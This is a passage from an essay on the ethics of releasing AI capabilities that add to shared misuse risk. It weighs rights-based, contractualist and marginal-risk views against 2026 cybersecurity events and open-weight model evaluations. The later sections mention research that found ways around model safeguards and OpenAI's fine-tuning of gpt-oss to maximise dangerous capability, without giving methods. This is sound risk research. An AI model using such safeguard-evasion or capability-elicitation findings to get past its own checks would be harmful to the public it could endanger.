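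Version A is like the river with 8 billion people downstream. With a threshold of 1 in a million, laboratory seven infringes no right, although its publication adds 250 expected deaths. We could lower the threshold to 1 in 100 million, but then the laboratory could split its result into four papers that each add a quarter of the risk and so fall below the new threshold.

Holm also considers requiring compensation for every infringement, which could go to everyone at risk or only to those who are harmed. If we price a death at $10 million, laboratory seven could pay each person on Earth about 31 cents for the risk, or $2.5 billion in total. It could instead promise to pay if the misuse happens, but the bill would then be $100 billion, more than most laboratories could raise, and the people killed could not receive it. Compensation can also fail when it is affordable. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism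 and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines a rule that lets people shoot at strangers' legs with a partly loaded gun if they fully compensate any injury. The shooters would still be acting wrongly. Holm concludes that the Paralysis Problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

### Measuring risk by what is normal

Smith keeps the threshold but measures it by how abnormal the harm would be instead of how probable. An outcome is abnormal, in his sense, to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If A's toaster kills B, we want to know what went wrong, such as whether the wiring was faulty or why A didn't put out the fire. If B dies in a game of Russian roulette, the death needs no special explanation, however many revolvers A chose from, because the bullet had to be somewhere.

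Smith ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank zero. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes it, minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act takes place. It is zero in the Russian roulette case and high in the toast case. Smith proposes that we have a right that others not act in ways that would make harm to us too normal an outcome. If harm would be a normal outcome for each person living downstream, dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million rights, while dumping it in the pond infringes only one.

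In version A the harm threshold is rather like the position of the bullet. Every whole number from 1 to 40 is as normal as any other, so a T of exactly 20 would need no special explanation. But the harm also depends on someone carrying out the attack. Deaths are a normal result of publishing another method if criminals regularly use published methods to attack hospitals, but not if nobody has ever tried. A laboratory's duties would therefore depend on how normal such attacks have become. That seems partly right, but a first attack can kill as many people as a tenth.

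The proposal has a larger weakness, which Smith partly acknowledges. Suppose fences and trespassing laws keep people away from the river, so that any contact with the water would call for an explanation. Dumping the chemical might then infringe no rights, even if the chance of harming someone is still nearly two in three. Smith says people who find this unacceptable will need to appeal to something besides individual rights.

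Repetition causes the same difficulty, because abnormality doesn't add up as probability does. If deaths would be an abnormal result of each of a thousand publications, and the publications don't make one another more dangerous, deaths would also be an abnormal result of all thousand together. Yet the probability that somebody dies could be close to 100 percent. Smith allows that one could recognise a right against high probabilities of harm in addition to the right he proposes, but one would then have to decide again where to set the threshold.

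### What each person could object to

Contractualists approach the problem through the objections individuals could make. On T. M. Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object only to what a principle does to them personally, and they can't add their objections together. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his, so the station must free him, however many millions are watching. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, traces the ban on adding objections together to the conviction that morality should protect individuals from being sacrificed for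 a greater total.

Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risks. Ex ante contractualists discount each person's objection to being killed by how unlikely that is to happen. Ex post contractualists count the objection of whoever will be killed in full, even if we can't yet say who that will be.

Endörfer illustrates the difference with air travel. Parts sometimes fall off planes, and ten million people who never fly each face a one in a million risk of serious injury from falling parts. Each has only a tiny ex ante objection, which the passengers' benefits easily outweigh. But about ten of them will be seriously injured, and losing an arm, for example, is worse than giving up flying. On the ex post form, those victims could reject any rule that allowed the flights, at least if nobody compensated them.

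Aaron James describes the choice between the two forms as a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If actual outcomes count, contractualists can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates. If only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how their theory differs from cost-benefit analysis. James prefers the ex ante form. His example is the rule that lets ambulances ignore ordinary traffic laws. The rule exposes everyone to a risk of being run over, but each of us also has a good chance of needing an ambulance one day, so it is to each person's advantage. He thinks we can justify the rule without adding up the deaths on each side.

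*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out in detail Johann Frick's argument for the ex ante form. In Frick's example, a million children will die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about a thousand of them will die. Suppose that for one child, Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The riskier vaccine is then worth 9.99 to her and the safer one 8. If we cared only about Ann, we would choose the riskier one, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child. The ex post form would require the safer vaccine, because we can be practically certain that some child will die from the other.

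Rüger finds the argument seductive but rejects it. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 others, only disfiguring the people in them and leaving each with a life worth 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one, so the first option is worth about 9.62 to each of them and the second about 9.52. On Frick's view, you should therefore let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why being unable to see into the boxes should make this right.

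Steuwer defends a version of the ex ante form that avoids this result. He thinks it matters whether the victim is already settled, not whether we know who it is. Somebody is already in the ordinary box, and that person can object to certain death. If a truly random device were going to pick the victim later, each hostage could object only to a small chance of death. In version A, if the attackers have already chosen a town, its people could presumably object to a 2.5 percent risk, even if no laboratory knew which town it was. If the attackers will choose at random later, each person can still object only to a risk of 1 in 32 million. It seems strange that the strength of people's objections should depend so much on when the attackers choose.

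Frick's argument is most convincing when the people at risk are also the people who benefit. Suppose laboratory seven's result would improve medical care enough to cut everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10 million. This reduction is more than three times the risk that publishing adds, so in expectation 800 lives would be saved and 250 lost. The laboratory could then tell anyone on Earth that publishing was in their interest. But suppose the only benefit is a promotion for one of its researchers. Losing a promotion is a greater burden than a 1 in 32 million risk of death, which most people would accept for a much smaller benefit. The ex ante form therefore seems to permit publication, even though it would add 250 expected deaths.

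Endörfer objects that the ex ante form is also callous towards victims. Suppose that everyone under the flight paths receives 50 cents for the risk, and a farmer who loses an arm receives nothing more. Before the accident, the 50 cents is worth as much to each person as a promise of $500,000 if they are hit, so the ex ante form gives nobody a reason to insist on the promise. Endörfer thinks we would plainly owe the farmer more than 50 cents. He also replies to James that if ambulances killed more people than they saved, we would have to reconsider their exemption. He thinks the ex post form is less strict than its critics suppose, because it permits many risky activities if the victims receive enough compensation. This is little help to the laboratories, because their victims would be dead and could not be compensated.

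### When many people die at once

The ex ante form faces a harder problem when a single event determines whether many people live or die. Steuwer compares cases in which each person's risk is the same but the number of people who die together varies. We can make the same comparison for a single publication.

| How the 250 expected deaths could arise | Risk to each person | Chance that anyone dies |
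|---|---|---|
| 8 billion separate risks | 1 in 32 million | Almost 100% |
| Version A, where 10,000 people die together | 1 in 32 million | 2.5% |
| One event that kills everybody | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 32 million |

The ex ante form treats all three rows alike, because each person's objection is equally weak. In the vaccine case, we could think of the policy as a million separate gambles, each a good one for the child concerned. We can't split up the misuse in version A this way, because it leaves either nobody or 10,000 people dead, and neither possibility appears in anyone's individual objection.

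The ex ante verdict also depends too much on how many people share the danger. Suppose the misuse could strike only one city of 100,000 people. Each resident would face a risk of 1 in 400 and have an objection 80,000 times as strong as before, although the publication would still add 250 expected deaths. On this view, a laboratory could make its publication easier to justify by ensuring that the attack might hit any city in the world.

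The ex post form does better in the first row, where somebody is almost certain to die and that person's objection counts in full. But Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only when the chance of at least one victim is close to 100 percent. In version A, one publication adds 2.5 percentage points and all twenty together reach only 50 percent, so it fails the test. Ex post contractualists can respond by treating the victim's objection as an objection to a 2.5 percent risk of death, which still outweighs a promotion. But in the last row, the same discounting leaves an objection to a 1 in 32 million risk, so they would have to say that a risk of killing everybody matters far less than the almost certain death of a few hundred people. Steuwer uses a case like this to show that they can't both discount objections and treat equal expected losses equally.

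Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, replies that ex post contractualists should give up equal treatment. Suppose you must either play Russian roulette on a person in front of you or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska thinks you should destroy the box, because contractualists owe justifications only to actual people. If you chose roulette and the box turned out to be empty, you would have risked a real person's life for the sake of someone who wasn't there. But a person inside the box could fairly ask why their life counted for less just because you couldn't see them. The argument also wouldn't help a laboratory discount the risk in version A, since all 8 billion people exist.

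It is hard to explain why a publication that adds 250 expected deaths is wrong without adding up the risks to different people. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations but may not provide a complete ethics of risk. Suikkanen combines it with the ex post form. Contractualists might also allow objections to add up when each concerns a risk of death, but not when each concerns something as minor as a missed football match. Steuwer rejects that proposal, partly because it would require us to choose which of two people to save on the basis of a trivial difference in risk, such as the danger from calling an ambulance for one of them. That implication seems easier to accept than ignoring 250 expected deaths.

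### Small risks that add up

Häggström begins his essay by asking you to imagine riding in a taxi with two members of your family when a bridge ahead starts to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. He admits that nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe, and that it could do far more good than saving five minutes. But 8 billion lives were at stake instead of four, and the driver at least asked his passengers. Häggström thinks Altman had an even stronger obligation to hold back than the driver.

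Some risks are still acceptable. Häggström wouldn't object to a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that a model ends civilisation, since crossing the street probably carries a greater one. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. He thinks this should weigh heavily, but he hesitates to settle the matter by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction we would accept for the sake of continued AI development. His own is 2 percent, because he hopes AI could save us from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is well below the current risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

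Even someone who agrees with Aaronson can't apply his figure to each release. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of their rivals. Häggström warns that after a few dozen such releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release carries an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving n of them is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release, to 49.3 percent. To keep the total risk for 35 releases at 2 percent, each could carry a risk of only about 0.058 percent, or 1 in 1,700.

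The laboratories' risks add up even faster than independent ones would. In version A, each publication uses up one more of the possible values of T, so twenty publications with a risk of 2.5 percent each create a total risk of 50 percent. Twenty independent risks of that size would total about 40 percent. A risk threshold of 5 percent per act would keep allowing publications until the misuse was certain.

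One reply is that risks we have already survived shouldn't count against the next release. If 34 releases have done no damage, the 35th still adds only a 2 percent risk. That is right as far as it goes, but Aaronson accepted his 2 percent in return for everything that AI might do for us, including protecting us from other catastrophes. A single release offers only part of that benefit, so it can justify only part of the risk. The acceptable risk has to depend on the benefit of each release, or a company could take the full 2 percent again with every new version. A threshold for the whole series avoids this, but then someone has to divide it between the companies, and each will find it easier to exceed its share when the others have already created most of the danger.

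### Asking everyone's permission

The taxi driver could make the jump permissible, or at least less bad, by getting his passengers to agree. It seems equally natural to say that Altman shouldn't risk other people's lives without their informed consent, just as a surgeon shouldn't operate without a patient's. But Häggström reports a difficulty raised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead, because somebody will always refuse. Without a veto, people can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to call their agreement informed consent.

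Häggström accepts that the medical idea doesn't fit large engineering projects, but he denies that companies may therefore do as they like. Even if AI causes no catastrophe, he expects it to disrupt the labour market and transform the rest of society, and he thinks the public should have a say in that. He asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He thought none of this existed when he wrote in August 2025.

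A vote isn't the same as everyone's consent. American voters could authorise a release by an American company, but about 96 percent of the people at risk live elsewhere. A treaty would represent more of them, though it would still bind those who had objected. Maheshwari and Nyholm's account suggests that public control could serve a more modest purpose, which is to check a laboratory's power. An independent body that can question the laboratory and refuse permission does this even if some people disagree with its decision. The residents of Chandler, who objected in the street, could have taken their objections to such a body. If it approved laboratory seven's publication, nobody could accuse the laboratory of deciding everyone's safety by itself, but the laboratory would still be adding 250 expected deaths.

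## How publishing or releasing AI capabilities adds to a shared risk

The figure of 250 expected deaths is based on the assumption that the laboratories' results are pieces of something larger, and that the misuse happens once enough pieces are public. A release can also add to a shared risk by giving more people a finished tool, or by making a capability available sooner, before defenders are ready for it. In some of these cases, there is no threshold that must be reached before harm occurs.

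### Pieces, holders and pace

If a misuse needs several pieces, it has a harm threshold, but the threshold varies between attackers. Suppose a skilled group could work out five of the fifteen pieces in version B for itself. It would need only ten from the laboratories, so fourteen publications would no longer be harmless. AI can also lower T, because a model that writes good code can supply code that nobody has published. If fourteen results were public, releasing such a model could make the misuse possible even though the other six laboratories had not published theirs.

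A missing piece may also appear soon after publication. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, discuss OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the largest versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. One objection was that GPT-2's writing was too hard to control to be useful in a disinformation campaign. Other researchers soon built models that were easier to control. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to consider the methods a paper is likely to lead to, as well as what it makes possible when it is published.

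Suppose a single tool is enough for misuse, and a developer gives it to 100,000 people. Each has a one in a million chance of misusing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody misuses it in a given year is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 90.5 percent, which leaves a 9.5 percent chance of at least one misuse. Over ten years, that chance grows to 63 percent. No set number of holders triggers the harm. One of the first ten might misuse the tool, or a million might all use it responsibly, and each extra holder only makes misuse slightly more likely.

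If each of the twenty laboratories gives such a tool to a different 5,000 people, and a misuse kills 10,000, each laboratory adds 50 expected deaths a year whatever the other nineteen do. When a misuse happens, one laboratory's release was decisive and the others played no part, and investigators may be able to identify that laboratory. But if all twenty supply equivalent tools to the same 5,000 people, a misuser who lacked one tool could use another, and the deaths are overdetermined again. So a laboratory needs to know how many new people its release would reach.

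Publishing can also speed up attackers. Suppose they will gain a dangerous capability in 60 weeks if nobody publishes, and each publication brings that date forward by one week. Defenders need 46 weeks to prepare. Fourteen publications leave them just enough time, and the fifteenth leaves them a week short, so T is 15, as in version B. Unlike in version B, the harm keeps growing after T. If all twenty laboratories publish, defenders are exposed for six weeks. If attacks kill 1,000 people in each of those weeks, any one laboratory could have saved 1,000 lives by not publishing, so the director of laboratory seven can no longer say that its publication changed nothing.

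However, organisations rarely all finish their defences on the same day. Some update their software within hours and others take years, so for each week earlier that a capability arrives, a few more are unprepared. Harm then rises gradually instead of starting abruptly at fifteen, and even the first publication does some harm.

One release can add to the risk in all these ways. An open-weight model might supply a capability that attackers lacked, make it available to anyone who downloads the model, and help rival developers build the next model sooner.

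### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publication can also reduce a risk, if defenders make better use of it than attackers do. In the debate over GPT-2, several teams used arguments from computer security to defend releasing similar models. They argued that malicious people could easily build their own versions, and that defenders must study an attack to stop it. Writing after that debate, Shevlane and Dafoe thought that such arguments often hold for software flaws but may not for AI, and they developed a general model to explain why.

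How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have found the result anyway, by themselves or through other attackers, whether they can understand it, and how much else they would need to use it. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The form of the release affects who these people are. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that came close to finding it, code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help those who couldn't afford the training.

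Defenders also gain little from what they would have found anyway or can't use. Otherwise, their benefit depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

The model has no equations, but a simple example shows how these factors combine. Suppose that 30 malicious groups would discover a method by themselves, that publication would enable another 20 to use it, and that defenders will develop a fix only if the method is public. Suppose also that the harm is proportional to the number of capable groups multiplied by the share of targets without the fix. Publication then raises the number of capable groups from 30 to 50 but limits their attacks to targets that lack the fix. It reduces the harm if the fix reaches more than 40 percent of targets, because 50 × 0.6 is 30. More generally, if i groups would have the method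 anyway and g groups gain it from publication, the fix must reach a share of targets larger than g/(i + g). If no attacker would have discovered the method, i is zero, and even a fix that reached every target would only restore the situation before publication.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They deliberately leave out whether another research group would soon publish the same result. Their question concerns a policy for all twenty laboratories, so it suits Kahn's duty of restraint better than the expected-harm account, which is based on what one laboratory's choice would change.

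Under this model, the case for publishing software flaws is strong, because attackers can often find them independently, programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it. The case is weaker in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

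Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is closer to the case of locks, where flaws are hard to fix once published. They give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. Software might detect fake voices, but using it could mean monitoring ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Large technology companies, which would have to build many of the defences, may also be the most likely to make the same discoveries on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though its other benefits may still justify it.

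### Software security in 2026

By 2026 AI models could find and exploit software flaws well enough to test whether software still favours defenders. On 7 April that year, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. This let defenders use it to repair important software while keeping it from attackers, which fits Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to compare different ways of disclosing the same thing.

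Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview and separates finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits it. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for searching. In curl, a heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Restricting the model therefore seems to have withheld a new ability to build attacks, though other models may already have been able to find many of the flaws.

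Fixing flaws has been harder than finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reports the security company VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger. In early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes dated from the previous two months. Anthropic had tens of thousands more findings that it hadn't made public, and according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the bottleneck was the number of people available to check them.

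The count understates what defenders achieved. It covers only open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and misses what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products, as Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026). In a May update, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The ledger's duplicates also rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first. If so, some flaws pose less risk than the ledger suggests, but attackers may be able to find them independently too.

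The October flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, show how a fix can stall even when defenders have a head start. A developer noticed one of the two flaws in 2024. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the small security team considered several repairs, but each threatened to break other software or create new problems, and the team couldn't agree on one. Nobody then knew how to exploit the flaw. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that outside researchers worked out how in August 2026, with the help of AI models that OpenAI offered only to approved users. Everyone involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready on 21 October.

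News of the flaws leaked only a day early, and without technical details. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that widespread attempts began soon after the patches. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's statement that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true of the discovery in August, but some attackers were ready to exploit them before the patches were released. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes companies and governments taking hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. By the end of the month, defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a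 rough week for security*.

Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October test in which an open-weight model turned fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. In the numerical example, attackers gain on the first day, while the share of targets with the fix starts near zero and rises only as people update. Publication may therefore make people less safe for some weeks before it makes them safer.

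This weakens the case for openness once drawn from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe's model still seems to identify the right factors, but in 2026 fixes often took longer to write and distribute than they had assumed for software. Damage has been limited so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic.

### What a laboratory can take back

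A laboratory that discovers it has made a mistake can correct some releases better than others.

| Form of release | What the laboratory can undo | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Its own listing, by retracting the paper | What readers have learned |
| Code | Its own download page | Copies that other people have made |
| Hosted access | Any user's access, or the whole service | Whatever users have already made with it |
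| Open weights | Its own download page | Copies, including those without safeguards |

Even an accidental publication can be impossible to reverse. On the evening before the PHP patches came out, one of the firms that had reported the flaws mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. The firm deleted the video, but copies spread. Open weights are just as hard to recall, and they provide more than a video or a paper because they are ready to run.

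Hosted access can let laboratories prevent misuse even after they have released their results. Suppose that all twenty have released their results in version B, but six offer theirs only as hosted services and attackers haven't yet used them. If a warning arrives in time, those six can withdraw their results and leave fourteen available, too few for the misuse. All six would have to withdraw, so each withdrawal would be decisive if the other five laboratories also withdrew. If all twenty had released their results as open weights, the warning wouldn't help, because the weights couldn't be withdrawn.

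Withdrawal also helps when the danger comes from the number of people who have the capability. If the developer with 100,000 users ends its service after one year, the risk of misuse over that period is 9.5 percent, compared with 63 percent over ten years. Withdrawal does less to slow the pace of development, because rivals who have seen a capability working know that it is possible and may already be building their own.

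### How far open-weight models lag behind

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by months. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the gap in general capability had averaged four months since January. In tests of computer attack skills that summer, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. In October Epoch AI put the lag in these skills at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, but it used a different measure, so this doesn't show that the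 gap has widened again.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If a lag of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, defenders who received it in April would have had until October or early November, about when VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in the open-source ledger. This date is only a rough guide. AISI warns that earlier results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made, and a model so far ahead of the trend might take longer to match.

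Open-weight models trail closed models much further in safeguards than in capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky computer security and biology tasks. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the computer security test. AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of open-weight models. Closed models have weaknesses too. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of models from xAI and Google. A company can repair such weaknesses in a model it controls, but an open-weight developer can't repair the copies that other people run.

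Open weights also help defenders. People can run them without sending data to a developer, adapt them to unusual tasks, and study them in safety research. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. They disagree about how quickly a defence spreads, which is also an important factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's model. A separate question is the marginal risk of a new open-weight release, meaning how much it adds to the tools already available.

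### Working with an unknown threshold

AISI and Epoch AI measure how far one model trails another, and VulnCheck counts flaws and fixes. These figures don't show how many public results would make a serious misuse possible, how likely a typical holder is to attempt one, or exactly how long defenders need, so a laboratory making a real decision has nothing as definite as T in the case of the twenty laboratories.

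On the expected-harm account, the answer therefore depends heavily on a guess, as it did when the possible values of T ran up to 400 instead of 40. The estimated risk from the 100,000 holders also depends on a guess. If each has a one in 100 million chance of misusing the tool in a year, instead of one in a million, the annual risk is about 0.1 percent instead of 9.5 percent. Even a small chance that the higher figure is right can account for most of the expected harm, as with doubts about what other laboratories will do.

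Causal accounts can apply without an exact value for T, the number of publications attackers need. If all twenty laboratories publish and attackers draw on everything public, each publication passes the NESS test whether T is 12 or 15. Similarly, a twentieth publication makes the misuse more secure for any T below twenty. But it remains unclear how much weight such a reason against publishing carries.

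People can also share a project without knowing how dangerous it is, so Kutz's account of who must answer for its consequences applies even if T is unknown. Dividing a safe number of publications fairly requires knowing T, because nobody can work out a fair share of fourteen publications without knowing that fourteen are safe. Kahn's duty of restraint requires only a significant risk that enough restraint could still prevent, but laboratories may disagree about whether such a risk exists. A laboratory that thinks attackers already have everything they need will see little point in holding back.

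A risk threshold is equally hard to apply. If it is wrong to impose a risk above 1 percent, distributing the tool is wrong at 9.5 percent and permissible at 0.1 percent, and the laboratory may not know which figure is closer to the truth. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a risk is small, which would count against release until they had better evidence. Smith's account needs no exact probability, since it depends on whether harm would require a special explanation. After the PHP patches, attempts to exploit a serious new flaw hardly require such an explanation, though a first deadly misuse still might.

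## Comparing one's own contribution with what others have done or would do

A laboratory that can't find out how many public results a misuse requires can still ask how much its own release would change. Laboratories often defend a release by saying that similar tools already exist, or that someone else would release the same thing anyway. In both cases, the laboratory accepts responsibility only for how much more harm can be expected if it publishes than if it doesn't.

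Suppose fifteen results in version B are already public when laboratory seven decides whether to publish. The attackers have what they need, so the subtraction gives zero. Now suppose only fourteen are public, but a rival will publish laboratory seven's result tomorrow if laboratory seven doesn't publish it today. Apart from a day's delay, the subtraction gives zero again. This second result is harder to check than the first, which depends only on what is already public, because it relies on a prediction about the rival, and the laboratory making that prediction usually has an interest in the answer.

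### What a release adds to existing tools

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea of marginal risk to open-weight models. Other researchers had warned that such models could help people make biological weapons or write fraudulent emails. Kapoor and colleagues thought that most of these warnings lacked a comparison. A model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but if the same information is on Wikipedia, the model's answer doesn't show that its release made anyone less safe. They proposed six steps for assessing a misuse:

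1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The baseline should include existing defences because they may work equally well against the new threat. For example, an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that doubles the number of such messages may lead to few extra frauds.

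Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded only that the six hadn't shown an increase in risk, not that they were mistaken. They also analyzed two cases themselves. They judged that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, where attackers and defenders had used similar tools for years. But they found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. Users can adapt an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and run it on an ordinary laptop.

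Version A shows why the total risk is a poor measure of one release's effect. Suppose the laboratories publish one at a time, and we attribute to each all the risk that exists once it has published. We then attribute 2.5 percentage points to the first, 5 to the second and 50 to the twentieth. These figures add up to 525 points, although the twenty publications together create a risk of only 50. If we attribute to each laboratory its marginal risk of 2.5 points, the sum is the correct 50.

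Assessing marginal risk works less well in version B. The first fourteen laboratories add nothing to the risk when they publish, the fifteenth adds all of it, and the last five add nothing. A reviewer who compares each result only with what is already public will approve the first fourteen, then blame the fifteenth laboratory alone for a danger that required all fifteen results. The reviewer should also have asked what risk the earlier results would create when combined with later ones.

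Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that their framework can settle whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, it covers only threats that someone has thought of, and it can't bring about the cooperation between companies that some threats require. Its results also go out of date. The low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The events of 2026 have cast doubt on both assumptions. A developer can repeat its assessment every few months, but it can't recall released weights if a later assessment comes out worse.

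### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI made a detailed comparison of this kind before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Attackers can alter a model once they have its weights, so testing how often the released version refuses harmful requests isn't enough. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous the model could become in the hands of someone with expertise and a large budget. The researchers trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in computer attacks. In biology, they compared these copies with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models that people could already download, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In computer attacks, they compared them only with o3.

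The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest open-weight model. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. But on most of OpenAI's biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 at computer attacks. In the paper's 2026 conference version, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the net new harm from the release was limited.

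The comparison was cautious in that Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so attackers could probably have made the rival models more dangerous than they appeared. The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret because OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses o3, but not someone who has downloaded gpt-oss. Two models with the same score may therefore not carry the same risk.

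The study also supports the release in two ways. Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models shows how much it added. Comparing it with o3 gives some indication of its absolute risk, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If open-weight models reached that level, a developer could no longer say its new model was safe, but could still say it was no worse than the others. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach a high or critical level without any single large step, so they think developers should consider absolute risk too.

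### Safeguards that depend on competitors

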